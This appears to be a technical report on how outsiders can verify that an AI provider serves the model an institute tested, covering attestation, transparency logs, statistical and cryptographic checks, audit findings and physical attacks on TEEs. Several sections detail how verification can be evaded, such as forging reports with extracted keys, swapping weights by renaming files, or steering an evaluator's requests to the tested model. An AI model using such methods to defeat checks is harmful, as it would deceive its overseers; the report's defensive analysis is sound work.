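Several companies now combine TEEs, remote attestation and a log in one exchange. The details differ, but the order is roughly this:

1. The server starts inside a TEE. The processor hashes the first software it loads, and each layer of software checks the digest of the next layer before starting it.
2. The user's app opens a connection and sends a fresh random number.
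3. The TEE creates a pair of keys for the connection. The processor signs a report that covers the measurement, the random number and the public key.
4. The app checks the signature with the help of a manufacturer's root key that it already holds.
5. The app checks that the measurement is in the log, along with the digests of any files that the server loaded later, such as the weights.
6. The app sends its message, encrypted so that only the TEE with the matching private key can read it.

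If a check fails, the app closes the connection without sending the message. Leaving out any one check would give the provider a way to cheat:

| Missing check | What the provider could do |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's signature | Write its own report on an ordinary server |
| Fresh random number | Reuse a report from a machine that ran R4 last month |
| Public key in the report | Borrow a report from another machine |
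| Comparison with the log | Run unlisted software in a genuine TEE |
| Expiry or withdrawal of old entries | Run an old logged version with a known flaw |

Suppose the provider has one genuine machine running R4 and a thousand ordinary servers running a cheaper model. An ordinary server could borrow a report by passing the app's random number to the genuine machine and returning the report it gets back. The signature, the number and the measurement would be correct. But the report would also contain the genuine machine's public key. The private key never leaves that machine's TEE, so the ordinary server couldn't decrypt the user's message.

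Measured software can still forward messages to an unmeasured machine if its code allows that. The app can check which code is running, but someone has to read that code to find out where it sends messages.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or Mac can run. Apple meant to keep these requests secret from everyone but the user, including its own staff. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers, called nodes, that Apple built around its own chips. Before sealing each node, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components. Several teams check the node again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors them. The node then receives a certificate for its keys.

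When a node starts, a separate security processor loads a list of permitted code that Apple has signed for that particular node. Nobody can add to the list while the node is running, and the node has no remote shell, the tool that administrators normally use to run commands on a distant server. A request then takes these steps:

1. The user's device puts together the prompt, the name of the model it wants and the settings.
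2. Apple's load balancer, the system that spreads work across machines, offers the device a small set of nodes that are likely to be free.
3. The device checks each node's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the software releases in the public log.
4. The device encrypts the request and gives the decryption key only to the nodes that pass.
5. A node decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the user's data.

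Apple promises to log the measurements of all code that runs on PCC. It publishes the software images within 90 days of logging or once relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. A monitor can therefore see at once that Apple has logged a new release but may wait up to 90 days to learn what is in it, by which time PCC may have used it to answer millions of requests.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download the releases and start one on a Mac. Apple offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code and up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code with any permissions the attacker chooses. It has also released the source code of the program that runs on the user's device and enforces the comparison with the log.

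An outsider can establish which software received a request, but Apple's description doesn't make clear whether the log also identifies the model's weights. Apple protects model files against alteration with the same mechanism it uses for code, but when it promises to log measurements, it mentions only code. Researchers who run a release on their own Macs use demonstration models.

Apple makes the chips, the software and the phone that does the checking. Trail of Bits, a security company, objected in its review *PCC* (2024) that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys", which limits what attestation can guarantee to users. The auditor Ernst & Young provides some outside evidence about how Apple prepares the machines, having examined the company's statement about its controls over PCC provisioning for the year to April 2026 (Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness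 of Its Controls*, 2026).

In June 2026 Apple began to extend PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key shouldn't be enough to fake a report. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the TEEs. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. Its devices still trust only software that Apple has approved.

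### Meta's Private Processing

Meta's system goes further than Apple's published description in one respect, because it explicitly logs models and system prompts. WhatsApp uses it for features such as summaries of unread messages. The third version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), from October 2026, sets out how one digest leads to the next:

```
AMD processor     measures  firmware, kernel, first start-up files
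start-up files    check     the main file system
main file system  contains  package loader and attestation agent
package loader    checks    serving software and other packages
```

If the machine has a graphics processor, the trusted execution environment (TEE) checks the processor's firmware and driver against values from NVIDIA, and shuts down if they don't match. The server loads models and system prompts separately from the operating system, so Meta can release each part on its own schedule. Before loading them, the server checks the proofs that they were logged.

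When a phone connects, the attestation agent creates a new pair of keys and collects the evidence in a bundle. The processor then signs a report containing two digests:

```
bundle      = phone's random number, AMD certificates, proofs of logging
report data = H(public key), H(bundle)
```

The phone recomputes both. If someone replaced the key or exchanged one proof for another, the digests would no longer match the signed report.

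Meta logs five types of artifact. Eligible researchers can inspect the binaries (the compiled programs), the revocation lists and the identities of authorised machines. Models and system prompts are private, so Meta logs their digests but doesn't share their contents. To release an artifact, Meta archives it, submits its digest to the log and stores the signature it receives. It then gives researchers the artifacts they may inspect. Security fixes that another company disclosed in confidence can delay this last step, typically by up to 90 days.

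Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs the log. It timestamps each digest, signs it and gives it a number one higher than the last. Anyone can fetch the latest numbers and submission times from Cloudflare. In a footnote, Meta describes it as "a simple log maintained by a third party", without a Merkle tree, so it has no inclusion or consistency proofs like those that certificate logs provide. The phone checks Cloudflare's signature instead, and users have to trust Cloudflare not to sign an entry for one of them and hide it from everyone else.

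Each signature also expires. The system software changes weekly, so its signatures last for weeks, while those for models last for months. To withdraw software or a model sooner, Meta adds it to a revocation list, which every server has to present with its report. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list lasts 24 hours. If Meta withdrew a faulty model at noon, a server that kept presenting the previous list could pass phones' checks until shortly before noon the next day.

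The phone checks the weights only indirectly. It connects to a front-end server, the orchestrator, which passes the work to other servers that run the models. The phone verifies the orchestrator, and the orchestrator verifies the model servers through the same kind of attested connection. An outsider relying on the weights' digest therefore has to trust that the orchestrator's code, which researchers can inspect, refuses unlogged models.

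WhatsApp users can keep the evidence in a transparency report, which is off by default and which the phone generates on request. It includes the attestation reports of all the TEEs that processed the user's data, the AMD certificates, and Cloudflare's signature with its time and number. A user could give this report to an institute, which could look for the same number in the public log. If the number were missing or belonged to another digest, the institute would have signed evidence of a split view. The report also contains the messages the user sent for processing, so the user would have to remove them before sharing the report or trust the institute with them.

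### Hiding the user from the router

Suppose the provider logs the untested model X alongside R4, runs X on a single machine and sends one chosen customer there. The customer's app would find X in the log and accept it. The institute would see that X exists but not who receives it, and if it asked, the provider could call X an internal trial. An attacker who had broken one machine's hardware protection could also steer a victim to it. In both cases, the system that assigns requests to machines has to recognise the target.

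Apple and Meta try to prevent this by separating the user's identity from the request. A relay run by another company receives the encrypted request, which it can't read, and forwards it to the AI company's gateway without the user's internet address. The gateway can read what it needs to route the request.

The gateway still has to reject unauthorised users without identifying legitimate ones. Apple does this with blind signatures. It signs a single-use credential without seeing it, so it can later confirm that the credential is valid but can't tell which device received it. Meta's anonymous credentials serve the same purpose. Meta also has the routing company, Fastly, distribute the public keys that phones use. If Meta distributed them itself, it could give one person a unique key and use it to recognise that person's requests.

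If the provider runs X on one of its 1,000 machines, a randomly assigned request has a 0.1% chance of reaching X. A customer who sends 50 separate requests has about a 5% chance of reaching it at least once, since 1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049. To raise that chance, the provider would have to run X on many machines, and X would then mostly reach other users.

Random assignment doesn't protect a targeted user if the provider can have a router break connections until that user lands on a particular machine. Meta therefore limits retries and sets a minimum number of machines to choose from. For some features, messages after the first connection go directly to the selected machine. This may reveal the user's address to Meta, but by then the choice of machine is fixed.

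The separation can fail to hide who users are. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that auditors found a flaw in Google's relay that could allow users to be identified from the timing of their traffic under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once. Measured software can also treat people differently after decrypting their messages, for instance by sending questions on a certain topic to another model. Hiding addresses doesn't prevent this, but the rule would have to be in the logged code or configuration.

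In most commercial AI services, by contrast, customers log in or send a key that identifies their account, so the provider knows whose request it is handling. For the claim about R4 to hold for each customer, the provider would have to take payment and enforce usage limits without letting the router see the account.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google's Private AI Compute, which serves features on Pixel phones, has a public ledger but keeps more of the checking inside the company. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a phone verifies a front-end server, which then connects to the servers that run the Gemini models. An internal Google service checks the servers against reference values that Google holds. Servers that pass receive a secret key, and phones communicate only with servers that can show they control that key.

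Google publishes the digests of the application binaries before they handle any requests, but its description doesn't mention the weights. In November 2025, it still planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and confirm that the evidence covered only published software. NCC Group (2025), a security company that Google hired, reviewed the front-end server's source code and the log's cryptography. The review gives outsiders an expert opinion on the system as it was then, whereas an attestation would let them check the server they are using.

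Google has since extended the system. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a store of personal information that is available across a user's devices. This memory affects the answers but differs for each person, so a shared log entry cannot cover its contents. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported that a version of Google's AI chip for confidential inference relies on AMD processors.

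OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers on November 25, 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the product isolates customer data in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) quotes OpenAI's product page on "verifiable" controls but mentions no public log or measurement of the weights. A related OpenAI feature runs automated safety checks on customers' requests. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, its staff see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. If such a check can block an answer, an outsider also needs the check's digest to identify the whole system.

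Under Anthropic's enterprise safeguards, announced in September 2026, customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys and receive automated alerts directly, according to 凤凰网. This limits what Anthropic's staff can read, but it doesn't tell a customer which model produced an answer. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a white paper, *Confidential Inference Systems*, on the design principles and risks of running models in TEEs.

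| Service | Public log | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Yes, covering all code | Protected against alteration; logging not stated |
| Meta's Private Processing | Yes, run by Cloudflare, without a Merkle tree | Digest logged, contents private |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Yes, covering application binaries | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | None mentioned | Not stated |
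| Anthropic's enterprise safeguards | None mentioned | Not stated |

These companies mainly want to show that they can't read users' data. The weights matter little for that purpose, because only the software around them can send data anywhere. This may explain why most of the companies describe in detail how they log code but say little about models. The same system could identify the model if they added the weights to the log.

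Other providers could build something similar. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents a system for serving language models on widely available TEEs, and Google Cloud offers software that lets an app check a server's attestation before sending a prompt. Users would still have to trust several companies and systems. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists hardware manufacturers, network operators and abuse monitoring systems among them.

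### Statistical tests of the answers

An outsider can test a provider's answers without its cooperation or any special hardware. Single answers reveal little, as the classifiers that Cai, Shi and colleagues tried on quantized models showed, but tests that compare many answers do better. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, and measured how similar the answers were within each set and between the sets:

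```
difference = average similarity within the service's answers
           + average similarity within the trusted copy's answers
           - 2 × average similarity between the two sets
```

If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times out of four. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test can't distinguish between a cheaper model, a quantized copy and a change in the serving software as the cause.

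For Llama, anyone can run the trusted copy. For secret weights such as R4's, the institute would have to collect the model's answers while it still had access and use them as the reference later. It would also need the provider to keep the same system prompt and sampling settings, or the test would wrongly flag the correct model.

Small shares of substituted answers are much harder to detect. Suppose a test recognises every answer from the wrong model and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine answers, which is far better than the methods above. If the provider substitutes 1% of its answers, the test will flag about 2% of them instead of 1%. The institute needs about 800 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% risk of a false accusation. If the provider substitutes 0.1%, the institute needs about 65,000. A provider that recognised the institute's account could send all of the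 institute's requests to R4, and the test would then miss the substitution however many answers the institute collected.

Such tests still complement attestation because they examine what users receive, including the effects of filters and system prompts, and don't depend on a chip manufacturer's keys. If a result is surprising, the institute could ask for the attestation evidence and the logged configuration.

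### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A provider could also prove mathematically that an answer came from particular weights. It first publishes a commitment to the weights. With each answer, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that running the committed weights on the prompt produces that answer. The user's app checks the proof, so the user doesn't need to trust the hardware.

The difficulty is that proofs take a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, a small fraction of the number in the largest models. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes, so it would be easy to send to a user. But if each answer needed a 15-minute proof, a machine could produce only 96 a day, and a service with a million daily answers would need more than 10,000 machines for the proofs alone.

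Proving a random sample would take less computation. The provider would publish digests of all its answers at the end of the day, and the institute would then choose which ones the provider had to prove. If 1% of the answers came from another model, a sample of 300 would include at least one with 95% probability, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. At 15 minutes each, the 300 proofs would take 75 hours on one machine. The behavioural test would need more answers and give only a statistical result, whereas a technical fault would be the only innocent explanation for failing to produce a requested proof. The institute would still have to check that the published list included the answers that users had received.

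The commitment also has to match the log. These proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so the provider usually has to convert the weights, and the converted copy has its own digest. The proof system's commitment also isn't an ordinary SHA-256 digest. If the institute recorded only the SHA-256 digest of R4's original weights, it couldn't tell whether a later proof concerned R4, so it would have to compute or verify the commitment during its tests.

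Cryptography can also hide prompts from the provider's machines, which is a separate task. *OpenPcc* describes the overhead of those techniques as still impractical for large language models. Companies already use TEEs at scale instead, but TEEs require trust in the hardware.

### When "tested" equals "running"

For the provider's statement to be true of the weights, three digests have to match:

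```
digest in the institute's signed report on R4
  = digest in the log entry for R4
  = digest in the attestation from the machine that answers
```

If the institute tested R4 over a remote connection, that connection needed to be attested, and the institute should have saved the machine's attestation report. Otherwise the institute's test report describes the behaviour of a model that it can't identify.

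The other parts of the system need the same comparison. Suppose the institute tested R4 in September and a user's app receives an attestation in December, with digests shortened here to four characters:

| Part | Tested in September | Running in December | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c41 | 7c41 | Same |
| Tokenizer | e092 | e092 | Same |
| Adapter | None | None | Same |
| System prompt | 19e0 | 5ab2 | Changed |
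| Sampling settings | b3d8 | b3d8 | Same |
| Filters | 44fa | 44fa | Same |
| Serving software | 03fd | c8e7 | Changed |

The provider can truthfully say that it is running the tested weights, but not the tested system, because someone has rewritten the system prompt. The new serving software may be a routine security update, since a provider that follows Meta's weekly schedule would have released about a dozen versions by then. Because each part has its own digest, the institute can ask to see the new prompt, repeat the tests that the prompt might affect, and have someone review the software.

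If a developer gives the institute a version with reduced safety guardrails, that version may have the same weights as the released one but different filters or a different system prompt. If the developer reduced the guardrails through training, the weights differ, and the report has to show which digest belongs to which version.

The clients described above accept any software in the log, so they would accept the untested model X as soon as the provider logged it. To insist on R4, the app must also require the institute's signed statement and check that the statement's digest matches the attested weights. The app needs the institute's public key to verify the statement, and a rule for what to do when the provider releases R8 before the institute has tested it. It could refuse to connect, or connect and tell the user that nobody outside the company has tested the model.

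## What can go wrong in the checks between client, log and hardware

A series of checks ties a logged digest to a running machine. If one is missing, an untested model can get through even if all the others pass. Two reviews of WhatsApp's Private Processing show how this happens in a real system.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by six consultants from the security company Trail of Bits. In February 2025, before the system launched, they spent two engineer-weeks on its design, six on its infrastructure and four on its code. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by NCC Group that took 115 person-days in the first half of 2025. Meta paid for both reviews and gave both teams its source code.

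The Trail of Bits team assumed that the attackers might be Meta employees with physical access to the servers. This suits the claim about R4, where outsiders want to check the provider itself. The team confirmed that phones refuse to connect to a TEE that shows signs of tampering, and that Meta has to log the code it runs there. It also found 28 flaws:

| Fix status | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational |
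|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly resolved | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| All findings | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

In April 2026, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* stated that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. But the audit report lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved. One is about which processors a phone should trust, and the other is about how hard it is for outsiders to rebuild Meta's software from source code.

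Many of the flaws come down to a question that the system failed to ask:

| Question | What the system did not check | Severity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which log? | Whether a proof came from a monitored log | High | Resolved |
| Which version? | How old the proof was | Informational | Resolved |
| Which contents? | The names of the files | Low | Unresolved |
| Was the check enforced? | Whether a failure stopped the server | Low | Resolved |
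| Was everything measured? | Some data that loaded at start-up | High | Resolved |
| Which hardware? | The graphics processor's identity | High | Resolved |
| Whose hardware? | Whether the main processor belonged to Meta | High | Partly resolved |
| Which history? | Whether each log entry followed from the last | Informational | Unresolved |

The severity ratings reflect the danger to users' messages. An institute that wants to know which model is running would rank some of these flaws higher, including two that Meta has not resolved.

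### Test logs and expired software

Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, and each proof contains a label, called a namespace, that identifies the log it came from. When Trail of Bits examined the system, neither phones nor servers checked the label. An engineer could have recorded malicious software in an unmonitored test log, and phones would have accepted the proof. If the same check were missing, a provider could record the untested model X in a test log, and the institute, watching the main log, would see only R4.

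The gap also let one type of server take the place of another. Private Processing uses one model to summarise messages and a second to check the summary against Meta's standards. Someone could have redirected the request to check the summary to a summarising server, which had its own valid proof.

Meta first gave its clients a list of trusted namespaces. The list excluded the test logs, but a client would still accept a proof from any namespace on it. In its October 2026 white paper, Meta describes a stricter rule. Each service has its own policy specifying which artifacts a server must prove and which namespace each proof must come from. The paper lists 12 namespaces, including separate ones for the language model, the prompts, the thresholds for integrity checks and a list of trending topics. An institute that monitored only the model's namespace would miss a new prompt.

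Proofs also never expired. If researchers found a flaw in a server's software and Meta replaced it, an insider could have kept running the old version with its old proof. Both reviews reported this problem. Hess and colleagues rated it informational, while Bakos Lang and colleagues put it among their three most notable findings. Meta responded with expiry dates, which gave system software three weeks at the time of the review.

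Expiry dates work only if the server's clock is right, and the operator can normally set it back. Meta's servers now get the time from an authenticated internet source when they start, then rely on a counter in the AMD processor that the operator's software can't influence. When the front-end server checks the servers behind it, it uses its own time or the time the phone sent, whichever is later.

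Expiry is a problem for models that stay in service for long. Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor*, the documentation for the service that signs the entries, states that a log rejects any digest it already contains, so a provider couldn't renew R4 by submitting the same digest to the same log. The provider would have to repackage the files to give the same weights a new digest, and the institute would have to confirm that nothing else had changed.

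### Digests without file names

Meta's digest of a private artifact, such as a model or a set of prompts, leaves out the file names, so it has the weakness shown earlier with two folders of prompts. Hess and colleagues found that someone could make the server use its short-conversation prompt for long conversations by renaming Meta's files, which wouldn't change the digest.

Swapping two prompts might do little harm, but the same trick works with models. Suppose a provider submits a folder that contains R4 and an apparently unused set of weights, X. The reviewers study R4 because the software loads that file. On the server, the provider renames the files so that the software loads X instead, and the digest still matches the log entry.

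Trail of Bits worried mainly about malicious code. In early 2025 Meta stored its models as pickle files, which can run code when a program opens them, so an attacker who swapped a file could have taken over the server. Meta has since moved to software that doesn't load pickle files. In its reply, Meta said that private artifacts can't run unmeasured code, and that its code reviews and access controls make a swap harder. The report's summary lists the finding as resolved, but its detailed results list it as unresolved.

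Meta's reply addresses the risk to messages better than the risk of a swapped model, because a swapped model can give different answers without running any code. Trail of Bits recommended a digest that covers file names, which would prevent the swap.

Model weights can also pose some privacy risk. Hess and colleagues note that someone could train a model to give unusually long answers whenever a message contains certain words. Encryption hides an answer's text but not its length, so an insider watching the network could tell which requests contained those words. Padding the answers would hide their length, but Meta had not added padding by the end of the review. The company agreed that the finding had a low impact, because the attack would be sophisticated and would reveal little about users it couldn't identify.

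### A failed check that didn't stop the server

A Private Processing server is supposed to verify its model and prompts before it starts work. To test this, the Trail of Bits team altered an artifact so that it no longer matched its logged digest. The verification program reported an error and failed, but the main service started anyway.

Meta's engineers had written a setting that made the main service depend on the verification, but the tool that built the server's software ignored that setting. Another setting still made the verification run first, so the programs started in the right order and nothing looked wrong. Phones couldn't detect the problem, because they checked the server's software and relied on that software to check the model. A provider with the same fault could have logged R4, loaded X and passed every check in the user's app.

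Meta corrected the setting, and in the fix review the server refused to start when verification failed. A test with correct files would not have revealed the fault, because the server started normally with them both before and after the correction. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, in which engineers deliberately supply a wrong file and confirm that the system rejects it. An institute could ask a provider to demonstrate this for each type of artifact in the log.

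### Data outside the measurement

Each of Meta's TEEs is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. A program called the hypervisor manages it from outside. Meta controls the hypervisor, so users shouldn't have to trust it, but it supplies some of the data that the virtual machine needs at start-up.

Two high-severity findings concerned data that the measurement did not cover. The virtual machine loaded some configuration settings after the processor had taken the measurement, and a malicious setting could make it run an extra program. It also accepted unmeasured tables describing the computer's hardware, and a false table could define a fake device with access to protected memory. In both cases, the phone would have received the expected measurement and found it in the log while an attacker's code ran inside the TEE.

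To fix the configuration flaw, Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings, whose values may have at most 50 characters and cannot contain most punctuation. For the hardware tables, it included the expected digest in the measurement, so a changed table no longer passes. Trail of Bits draws the general rule from these cases that developers should either measure a piece of data or treat it as potentially hostile.

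Restricting a value's form can keep out malicious code, but it doesn't identify a model's configuration. If a provider supplied R4's sampling settings this way, the server could confirm that each one was a number in the permitted range, but the institute wouldn't know whether the provider had changed the number since the tests. The settings would have to be measured or logged.

### Which chip signed the report

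A valid signature on an attestation report is useful only if the phone has enough information about the chip that made it. Four of the eight high-severity findings concerned this information.

Meta's servers switched their graphics processors into a protected mode but didn't verify that they were genuine. A fake device could have posed as the graphics processor, copied the data and passed it to a real one in ordinary mode. The server now verifies the graphics processor before starting the main service.

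The attestation reports also lacked a fresh random number from the phone. Someone who broke into a TEE once could have copied its report and its connection key, then impersonated the TEE from an ordinary computer for as long as phones accepted the report. Meta now includes the phone's random number in each report.

Another flaw concerned the version of the processor's firmware, the low-level software that AMD updates to fix security problems. AMD's chips derive their signing keys from a secret and the firmware versions:

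```
signing key = derive(chip's secret, firmware versions)
```

Phones used to rely on the firmware version number inside the report, which compromised firmware could falsify. They now compare that number with AMD's certificate for the key that signed the report. The certificate is good evidence of the firmware version because old firmware can't compute the key for a newer version.

Finally, phones accepted reports from any genuine AMD processor, whoever owned it. Hess and colleagues note that signing keys extracted from some AMD chips were freely available online, and that AMD still issued seven-year certificates for those chips. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, AMD could not revoke an individual chip's certificate. An attacker could therefore have used a published key to forge a report without access to any of Meta's machines.

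Meta now logs a digest of the certificate for each processor it approves. Trail of Bits considers the problem only partly resolved, because Meta records a processor's identity when it first enrols the machine and can't be fully sure where the chip came from or whether someone had tampered with it. Outsiders can't check this either. Meta considers the log sufficient protection for now and plans to add cryptographic proof of each machine's identity.

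### A log whose entries aren't linked

Cloudflare signs each entry in Meta's logs separately, and no entry depends on the one before it. Hess and colleagues explain that Cloudflare could therefore give one reader digest A for entry 50 and another reader digest B. Both signatures would be valid, and all the other entries could be identical, so the readers would notice the difference only if they compared entry 50 itself.

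Trail of Bits suggested linking the entries in a hash chain:

```
Now:     entry 51 = signature on (51, time, new digest)
Linked:  log digest 51 = H(log digest 50, new digest)
```

When log entries are linked, two readers who agree on the latest log digest also agree on everything before it. With 1,000 unlinked entries, they have to compare 1,000 digests. The team recommended eventually using a Merkle tree, which would also provide short proofs.

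Meta replied that rewriting the log would require two separate companies to cooperate, and that future versions would not rely on trust in any particular third party. Meta had not made this change by October 2026. Its white paper still describes a simple log, and the signed entries in Cloudflare's documentation have no field that refers to the previous entry. Cloudflare forbids anyone from publishing an entry twice, which constrains Meta as long as Cloudflare enforces the rule, but outsiders have no proof that it does.

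Cloudflare's *Monitor the Auditor* describes Plexi, a free tool anyone can use to check the signatures. For WhatsApp's log of users' encryption keys, Plexi also verifies a cryptographic proof for each update. Cloudflare's service can therefore handle stronger evidence than Meta supplies for its AI artifacts.

Trail of Bits rated the finding as informational because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside the scope of its review. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare and Fastly have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so users depend on the two providers' fear of damaging their reputations. Independent witnesses would reduce that dependence, but they need a consistency proof before they can co-sign a checkpoint, and a log of unlinked entries can't produce that proof.

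### Physical attacks

All these fixes assume that nobody can extract secrets from a working TEE. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 weakened this assumption. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail.

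| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory | TEEs affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory on Intel; false measurements on AMD |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | A machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys on Intel; keys from software inside the TEE on AMD |

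Meta's servers use AMD's SEV-SNP, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, and WireTap and TEE.fail exploit this repetition to work out secret keys. Battering RAM instead redirects the processor's requests to other parts of the memory. NCC Group had noticed a related weakness before these attacks appeared. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that AMD's chips track the ownership of each block of memory in a table that has no cryptographic protection, so an "industrious attacker" could build custom memory chips to alter the table.

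In its report, Trail of Bits advised Meta to use only AMD's Genoa generation or later, because researchers had published cheap attacks that extracted signing keys from the two previous generations. The TEE.fail attack appeared two months after the final version of the report and works on DDR5, the memory that Genoa servers use.

On AMD machines, TEE.fail obtained keys from software inside the TEE, not the chip's own attestation key. Meta's servers now create a new key pair for each connection, so a stolen connection key would expose one conversation, and the attacker would have to keep the interposer in place to steal more. An attacker with a chip's attestation key could instead sign any number of false reports without returning to the machine.

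AMD, like Intel, replied that such physical attacks are out of scope, and it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Protection against these attacks therefore depends on whoever guards the servers, which in R4's case is the provider.

Suppose the provider extracts the attestation key from one of its own chips and runs X on ordinary servers. Whenever a user's app connects, the server uses the extracted key to sign a report containing the app's random number, the server's public key and R4's measurement, copied from the log. The app finds a valid manufacturer's signature and a logged measurement, so it sends the message. Witnesses and monitors can't detect the fraud, because the log entry for R4 is genuine and nobody has altered the log's history.

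The certificate behind the report still identifies the chip. If the app accepted only chips on a public list, it would reject a key taken from a processor bought elsewhere, but it would accept one taken from the provider's own machines. An institute could look for such a key by collecting connection records from volunteers, such as WhatsApp's optional transparency reports, which include the attestation certificates. In a service with 1,000 machines and random routing, each chip should appear about twice in 2,000 connections. A chip that appeared 400 times would suggest that many servers were sharing its key. The provider could spread the traffic over more stolen keys, but it would have to attack more machines to get them.

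Meta's white paper lists several defences against physical attacks, including encrypted memory, data-centre security and anonymous routing. It treats an attack on the attestation method itself as out of scope, arguing that this would require collusion with the hardware vendors, but the researchers who carried out the 2025 attacks did so without the vendors' help. The paper also acknowledges that NVIDIA's Hopper graphics processors don't encrypt their own memory or the links between them. Meta argues that the speed of these links and the lack of commercial equipment for intercepting them reduce the risk.

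Bakos Lang and colleagues were less concerned about hardware attacks, which they thought would require physical access, custom tools, advanced skills and possibly luck. They judged such attacks infeasible as long as the logs included the identities of Meta's devices. This reasoning applies better to outside attackers than to Meta, which has access to its own servers and can hire people with the necessary skills.

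Hess and colleagues propose physical controls that outsiders could help verify. Security staff and independent reviewers would inspect new hardware, then lock each server in an enclosure with numbered, tamper-evident seals. The server would keep the key that proves its approval only in temporary memory, and opening the enclosure would cut the power and erase the key. Before the server could return to service, Meta would have to investigate why the enclosure was opened and have third parties check and replace the seals. Approvals would expire after about 24 hours and connection certificates after about one hour, limiting how long a stolen key remained useful.

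## Whether everything that happened was logged

Suppose the provider serves the untested model X to a few customers for one weekend and never submits it to the log. On Monday the log holds R1 to R7, exactly as it would if X had never run. The institute downloads every entry, verifies the proofs and the witnesses' signatures, and finds nothing wrong.

A log is complete for a given kind of event if every such event has an entry. Auditors of company accounts distinguish completeness from occurrence, which means that every recorded event really took place. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies the distinction to records that a company keeps about its own AI agents, and proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't establish completeness. The proof compares two possible histories, which for the provider would look like this:

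```
History 1:  provider runs R1 to R7          log: R1 to R7
History 2:  provider runs R1 to R7 and X    log: R1 to R7
```

The log is complete in History 1 and incomplete in History 2, but it contains the same seven entries in both, so an auditor who reads only the log can't tell whether it is complete. More witnesses wouldn't help, because they would sign the same seven entries.

A single piece of outside evidence can prove that a log is incomplete. If a customer saved an attestation report from the weekend that contains X's digest, and the log has no matching entry, the institute can show that the provider left something out.

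### Refusing what is not in the log

The general remedy for unlogged events is to have a mechanism that the provider doesn't control check each event for a log entry and block it if the entry is missing. This check has to happen at a point the event can't bypass.

| Event | Who can refuse | What can still happen without an entry |
|---|---|---|
| A website presents a certificate | The visitor's browser | Attackers use an unlogged certificate against software that doesn't check |
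| A server answers a user's app | The app | The provider serves a model through another channel |
| A laboratory's staff use a model internally | Nobody outside the laboratory | Any use at all |

Browsers that require logging make certificate logs complete only for the certificates they accept, not for every certificate an authority issues. Firefox began requiring logging years after Chrome, and until then an attacker could still use an unlogged certificate to deceive Firefox users.

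The same limit applies to AI apps. Apple's and Meta's devices reject servers that run unlogged software. The provider of R4 could build the same check into its app, yet serve X to business customers whose programs connect directly without this check. The app's check would support the claim that every model the app accepted is in the log, but not that every model the provider served is there.

Internal use is the hardest case. Suppose the provider's engineers work with R8 for months before its release. The provider runs the servers and writes the programs that connect to them, so it could make those programs refuse unlogged models, but it could also remove the check without any outsider noticing. Encrypting the weights and releasing the key only after logging, as dstack does with its services' keys, wouldn't be enough, because the provider trained the model and may hold an unencrypted copy.

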